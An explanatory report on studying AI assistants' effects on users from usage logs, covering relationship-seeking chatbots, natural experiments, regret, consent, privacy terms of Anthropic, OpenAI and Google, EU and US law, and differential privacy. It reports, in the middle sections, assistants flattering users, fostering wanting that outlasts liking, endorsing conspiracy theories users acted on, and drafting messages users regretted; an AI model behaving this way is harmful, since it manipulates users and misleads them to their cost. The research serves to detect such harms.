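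The researchers distinguished liking an experience from wanting more of it, and measured wanting by how sad people felt at parting from the AI. Across all versions, 45% of people came to like and want the AI more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person came to want the AI more but like it less. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last week of the study, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose access.

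In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference a month later. One conversation can still have an immediate effect. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time they shared their emotions.

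These results undermine the common practice of judging a product by whether people want to keep using it. If an operator gives one group a warm assistant and another a formal one, then asks each group after a month, the warm one may score higher because using it made people want warmth. Short tests have a different fault, since they measure the warm assistant's appeal when it is highest. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings of single conversations, which developers commonly use in training, overestimate how engaging people will find relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

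It is hard to define what is wrong with changing someone's wants without first deciding what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it steers them into situations where their actions serve their own goals poorly. An analyst can apply that test only after separating people's goals from their errors.

### Pauses, delays, defaults and regret

Some natural variation could help separate momentary wants from considered ones. Suppose a brief fault pauses a feed after a random item, so that users have to decide whether to go on. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, visits to two services can both average eight items, one because its content is good (q = 0.875, p = 0) and the other because its content is hard to resist (q = 0.8, p = 0.75). Users of either service normally leave after one item in eight. When the feed pauses, they still leave one time in eight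 on the first service, but one time in two on the second, because half of the time their reflective self already wanted to leave. On a real service, some people would also leave because the pause annoyed them, so the analyst should check whether they come back soon.

Return visits are also informative because, in the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, even though the impulsive self prolongs the visit. Milli and colleagues describe a 2024 recommender system by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of people's returns to judge whether its recommendations served their considered preferences. Kirk and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since people may also return because they have come to want something they enjoy less.

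A delay could have the same effect as asking the student on Monday to choose for Thursday. If an overloaded service asks users to choose today what they will receive tomorrow, more of them may choose hints. But some users will have a deadline tonight and go elsewhere, so the analyst can't fairly compare the patient users who remain with everyone who used the service before.

Users who keep a default setting don't necessarily prefer it. Suppose 80% of students use hints when hints are the default, and 20% use them when full solutions are the default. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 20% always choose hints, 20% always choose full solutions and 60% keep whichever default they get. Those 60% may be indifferent, busy or unaware of the setting, and we can't tell from changing the default which option they would endorse.

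*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) provides more direct evidence about later regret. It asked people to rate an AI's answers immediately and again after acting on them. The two ratings often differed, especially on accuracy and relevance, which suggests that immediate ratings are too generous. But someone who changes a rating after discovering that the answer was wrong may still want exactly what they wanted before. The change shows that they lacked information when they first rated the answer, not that they rated it on impulse.

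In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs or hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs up more often than average.

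Some of these users changed their minds within the same conversation. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Many seem to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships, and most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if users returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. A user whose log shows no regret may therefore be content, may have regretted the choice elsewhere, or may still not know that anything went wrong.

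## Do users consent to being studied this way?

Sharma and colleagues could search 1.5 million conversations for signs of regret because Anthropic had stored them. The users wanted help with something, and few would have thought of themselves as research subjects. WildChat's users agreed in advance to share their chats, but many of the methods described so far work best on records that companies keep for other reasons.

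### What research needs that the service does not

An assistant needs little stored data to answer a question. When users of Google's assistant Gemini turn off a setting called Keep Activity, Google keeps their chats for 72 hours and uses only the last 24 hours as context for its replies, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

Research usually needs more information about each user. Tribbia's method for studying model updates worked best with seven weeks of each person's earlier use. Zhu and colleagues had to leave out anyone with three sessions or fewer. To distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary mood, an analyst needs an identifier that links each person's sessions over months. Replaying prompts requires the original text. Adjusting for expertise or patience means inferring traits that users never mentioned.

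Linking a person's sessions removes confounding from stable facts about them, such as their job, home town and family. But these facts also identify people. Suppose a service has 10 million users. In one session, a user asks about bin collections in a town where one user in 2,000 lives, so she could be any of 5,000 people. In another she asks about working night shifts as a nurse, and in a third about feeding her twins. If one user in 50 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and the three facts are unrelated, only about two people fit all three sessions. Without the link, each session would leave at least 5,000 possible people.

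Logs can be linked to a person even without a name. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers, with a number in place of each user name. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town.

Chat logs can reveal more than search logs because people explain their situation to a chatbot. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the typical user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

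Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which software had detected an explicit statement about the user, such as their age or religion. They asked Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, to guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from what remained. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender. Guessing someone's gender shrinks the group of people a record could belong to, even though it doesn't reveal their name. Newer models can probably infer more.

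The model also misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men, and it didn't place any user aged 45 or over in the right age group. An analyst who used these guesses to adjust for gender would count many female programmers as men and leave much of the confounding in place. Inferring hidden traits can therefore intrude on users' privacy without solving the analyst's problem.

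People also disclose most in the conversations where a harmful change would matter most. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations overall, 51% of those about health and more than half of those about mental health. Disclosure was also more common when people treated ChatGPT as a companion. Do and colleagues used public Reddit posts to study changes to companion services. A similar study using the services' own logs would need some of their most private records, including details about users' friends and relatives who never used the service and can't consent through it.

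### Consent when nobody runs an experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 people without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that a company had tried to alter users' moods without asking. The researchers had relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy for consent. Forbes reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal, PNAS, later published an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

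A few months before that paper appeared, Lorenzo Coviello and colleagues, including Kramer, published a natural experiment on much the same question, using rain as an instrument. When it rained in a city, people there posted gloomier messages on Facebook, and so did their friends in cities where it was dry. The researchers didn't change anyone's feed, and the study caused far less controversy.

People who defend studying logs without specific consent can point out that an outage or rain would have happened anyway, so the study exposes nobody to a new treatment. Asking for consent first would also change who is in the sample, as METR found with developers, and a company may have no way to ask people who have already left its service.

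The argument is stronger when the study looks for harm. Companies already use logs to improve their products and increase engagement. If they use the same logs to learn what keeps people talking but not to check whether long conversations leave them worse off, users bear the privacy risk and miss a possible benefit. OpenAI would have needed to do more research on the users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o to learn what happened to them later.

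But manipulation was only one of the objections to the Facebook study. The danger of a leak is the same whether the company caused a change or only recorded it. The results can also be used against the people who supplied the data. A study of an outage that shows how much users depend on an assistant also suggests how much more the company could charge them. Someone might gladly contribute to research on loneliness but not to research on pricing, and a general clause about research doesn't let them agree to one and refuse the other. The company also chooses which questions to study and which answers to publish.

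A natural experiment can also be partly planned. If managers delay an update in some countries because a staggered launch will be easier to analyse, users' conditions depend on the research. Calling the result a natural experiment would hide a decision that somebody should have reviewed.

Under the US federal Common Rule, a study that uses identifiable private records counts as research on human subjects even if the researchers never contact anyone. An ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights. The rule doesn't generally bind a company that pays for its own research. In the Facebook case, Cornell University decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only results.

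Waiving consent seems easiest to justify for a study that counts harms, publishes its findings and doesn't need to identify anyone. It is much harder to justify for a study that profiles individuals to set prices or lengthen sessions. An outside board could distinguish between these studies, which a user can't do when clicking "accept" on a company's terms.

### What the companies' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default, while most business customers were excluded unless they opted in. A reader had to consult at least six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats.

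Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. It replaced its opt-in system in August 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had to choose a setting by 8 October to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic (2025).

The table below shows the main terms for personal accounts in 2026. It draws on Google's notice, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Anthropic's default comes from a copy of the policy that took effect in July 2026, held by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas, the latest version it has archived, dated 10 September, mainly changed the rules for Korean users.

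| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to stop it | Training setting | Training setting or temporary chat | Turn off Keep Activity or use temporary chat |
| Usual storage | Deleted chats go within 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Deleted chats go within 30 days | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
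| Main exceptions | Flagged chats, 2 years; feedback, 5 years | Chats already de-identified for training; legal and security needs | Chats seen by human reviewers, up to 3 years |

These settings mainly control training, which is different from studying how people behave. OpenAI removes identifying details from personal data and uses the result to analyse how people use its services and to conduct research. Google says Gemini's settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. It also keeps some information, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account. That could be enough to study engagement, even if every chat is gone.

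ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy added research on "the societal impacts of AI" to its list of purposes, and a statement that the company may publish aggregated or de-identified findings. Anthropic's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, describes studies that users can choose to join but doesn't mention this broader purpose. Users who opt out of training may reasonably believe they have also opted out of research, but they would probably be wrong at all three companies.

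Rating an answer can also override a user's settings. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of their chats along with it, may use these chats to improve its models, and can keep them for three years. Anthropic may store the whole conversation when someone clicks thumbs up or down. Users who rate one answer may not realize that they are also contributing a conversation to the company's records.

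An operator that promises to delete prompts after a study can't guarantee that it will, because a court may require it to keep them. During its legal dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said that it would keep some user data from April to September 2025 in secure storage, for legal purposes only.

### What European law requires

Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must state its purposes when it collects personal data and cannot later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The law treats scientific research as compatible if the researcher applies safeguards, such as replacing names with codes.

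The company also needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but for research on how people use their services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rely largely on legitimate interests. Under this basis, the company's interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and users' own interests and rights must not outweigh it. Suppose a company wants to know whether an outage made people less active. Counting active users the following week would probably count as necessary, but reading a year of their chats probably wouldn't, because the company could answer the question without doing so. Users can object to processing on this basis, and information about health or religion requires a further justification, such as explicit consent or a specific research law.

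In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied these principles to AI models. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing a model with personal data, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect and on protections such as an easy way to object. It also said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. This matters for withdrawal because Anthropic states that a chat will remain part of any model already trained on it.

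The European Data Protection Board adopted its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) on 15 April, and public consultation closed on 25 June. The draft covers companies as well as universities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). A company must show that its work is genuinely scientific, using six factors that include a methodical approach and adherence to ethical standards. Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data* (2026), a law firm summary, lists among the draft's main subjects the presumption that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected. A published study of whether outages harm users should qualify more easily than a private analysis of which customers would tolerate a price rise.

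EU governments also want to change the GDPR itself. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position would keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for replacing identities with codes and simplify the rules for AI training. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that it would create "massive loopholes for AI". The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules continued to apply. If the current definition of personal data is kept, a log that identifies users only by codes will remain personal data for any company that can match the codes to accounts.

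### What American law adds

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company's own promises matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a privacy policy. King and colleagues note that the FTC has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they built with it, although none was a large developer of language models. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and had sought documents about privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law, but they give the FTC a chance to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

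### How opting out changes the sample

Opt-outs protect people, but they also affect which users appear in a log. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 2,000 of whom do confidential work. Of the confidential group, 60% have opted out of research, compared with 10% of everyone else. During an outage, 50% of the confidential group and 20% of the others switch to a rival.

| | All users | Users left in the log | Switched, among those in the log |
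|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential work | 2,000 | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Other work | 8,000 | 7,200 | 1,440 (20%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,840 (23%) |

The true share who switched is 26%, not 23%. This error would remain even if the cause of the outage were perfectly random, because a natural experiment makes comparisons fair only among the people in the log. Without assumptions about the 2,000 missing users, the operator could conclude only that the true share is between 18% and 38%. It could correct the estimate by weighting if it knew how many of the missing users did confidential work, but inferring this from their conversations would mean doing what they had refused to allow.

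Storage periods create a similar bias. Google keeps a Gemini user's chats for 18 months by default, but for only three days if the user turns off Keep Activity. Long studies of conversations therefore overrepresent people who are relaxed about privacy or never look at their settings. People may also delete chats that embarrassed or upset them, which would lead later studies to underestimate harm.

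A change in the terms can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a researcher could use only Anthropic chats from people who allowed training on them. In early 2025, the sample would have contained only people who had opted in. By late 2025, it would also have contained people who had accepted the new default. If a model update fell between the two dates, both the model and the mix of users would have changed.

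Some companies pay for access to usage data. Demirer and colleagues write that developers on OpenRouter get a 1% discount for letting the site use their calls in its rankings. OpenRouter says the discount is instead for letting it use the content of prompts and answers to improve its product, a setting that is off by default. It says its rankings use metadata, such as token counts and latency, from every request. It also categorises a small sample of prompts from customers who haven't opted in, and stores the results without identifying the customers.

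The price studies based on token counts didn't rely on a sample recruited by the discount, but a study of the prompts might. A customer who spends $10,000 a month saves $100 by opting in, while one who spends $10 saves 10 cents. The sample will therefore over-represent large customers and people who care about small savings. Those people may also react more strongly to prices, so an analyst who studied only them could overestimate the price elasticity for everyone. OpenAI similarly offers some organisations free daily tokens on the traffic they share. Enterprise customers, who may have the most confidential work, can't take part.

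Studies that ask for consent also have this bias, because people who agree may differ from people who decline. Zaman and Garimella's donors handed over years of conversations for a modest payment, which many people would refuse to do at any price. A more polite request wouldn't remove the bias, but researchers can report how many people declined and show how much the results would change if those people differed from the donors.

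### Summaries that nobody has to read

A company can avoid some of these risks by keeping less data. In the paired-draft design proposed by Athey and colleagues, it could generate both drafts during the conversation, record their lengths, which one it showed and whether the user accepted it, and then delete the text. But it would have to decide in advance which features to measure, because it couldn't go back later to check whether, for example, warnings mattered more than length.

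Another approach is to let software read the conversations and show people only summaries. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A language model describes features of each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details. The system groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the summaries for private information. Analysts then see topics such as "help with tax returns" and how common they are.

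Clio's output could support a simple event study. Suppose conversations about repairing a relationship rise from 400 to 520 in the week after an update, while other topics don't change. Without reading any conversations, the analyst would learn that the update may have attracted more of them. But the analyst couldn't tell from the counts whether 120 new people had arrived or the same people had come back more often. That would require linking each user's sessions, at least inside the system. The minimum group size also hides rare problems. Users may still object to software reading their conversations for research.

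Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and even plain counts can reveal what one person asked about. Suppose a company never publishes counts for groups smaller than 30. If it reports that 12 of 40 people in a group asked about debt, and then 11 of 39 after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left also knows, despite this rule, that this person had asked about debt.

### Adding noise to the results

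Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result. The guarantee is that, for any possible result,

P(result with a person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much one person's data can affect what others see. At ε = 0.1, including someone can raise the chance of any result by at most 11%. At ε = 1, it can multiply that chance by up to 2.7. A smaller ε therefore gives more protection.

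One person can change a count of people by at most 1. To protect the people in such a count, the company can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. Suppose an outage hits 40 users and the analyst wants to know what share came back the next day. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people, or 3.5 percentage points of the share. At ε = 0.1, it is 14 people, or 35 points, which makes the result almost useless.

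The table compares this noise with ordinary sampling error, assuming about half of the users came back. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Users in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Relative to group size, privacy noise shrinks faster than sampling error as the group grows, because the company adds the same amount of noise to a count of 20 as to a count of 2,000. At ε = 0.1, the two are equal at 800 users. Above that, sampling error is larger.

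Each extra question weakens the privacy protection. If the analyst asks ten questions about the same 40 users at ε = 0.1 each, the total can reach ε = 1. For that total, the analyst can get either one fairly precise answer or ten that are too noisy to be useful. Using an instrument can also amplify the noise. In the earlier example of servers with a length cap, the analyst divided the difference in acceptance by 0.25, which would multiply any privacy noise in that difference by four.

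Totals, such as the number of tokens used, are harder to protect than counts of people because one customer can account for a huge share. Suppose 100,000 customers use 5 billion tokens a day and the largest uses 2 billion. At ε = 1, the company would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 billion tokens to hide whether that customer was in the data. If it counted at most 1 million tokens from each customer, the standard deviation would be only 1.4 million. For OpenRouter's GPT-5.6 discount, a capped total would have been a poor measure of revenue, but it would have shown how the typical customer reacted better than an uncapped total.

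### Which studies would still work

Differential privacy at ε = 1 would barely change the results of studies of large groups, provided that each person counts once. Such studies include a randomised test with thousands of users, a comparison of daily active users around an update, and a count of how many people ask for a revision before and after a fault. An operator could even follow the same users through an update, as long as it linked their records internally and published only totals with noise added.

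Counts of rare harms can also remain useful after noise is added. If each of the roughly 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached came from a different person, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would hardly matter. But Sharma and colleagues could not have learned from noisy counts that many of these people regretted sending the messages, unless they had already known to look for regret.

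The studies most at risk are those of short outages that affect few people and those that divide users by job, country and habits into tiny groups. Correcting for self-selection often requires groups that small.

Differential privacy also covers only what a company releases. The original log still exists, and an employee, a hacker or a court order could expose it. Deleting linked records when a study ends reduces this risk, but then nobody can check the analysis or follow the same people for longer.

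Differential privacy cannot make it safe to infer a specific person's goals, whatever the value of ε, because it works by making any one person's data nearly irrelevant to the result. To learn whether a particular student prefers hints or full solutions, an assistant has to use that student's own record, and it can ask her permission first.
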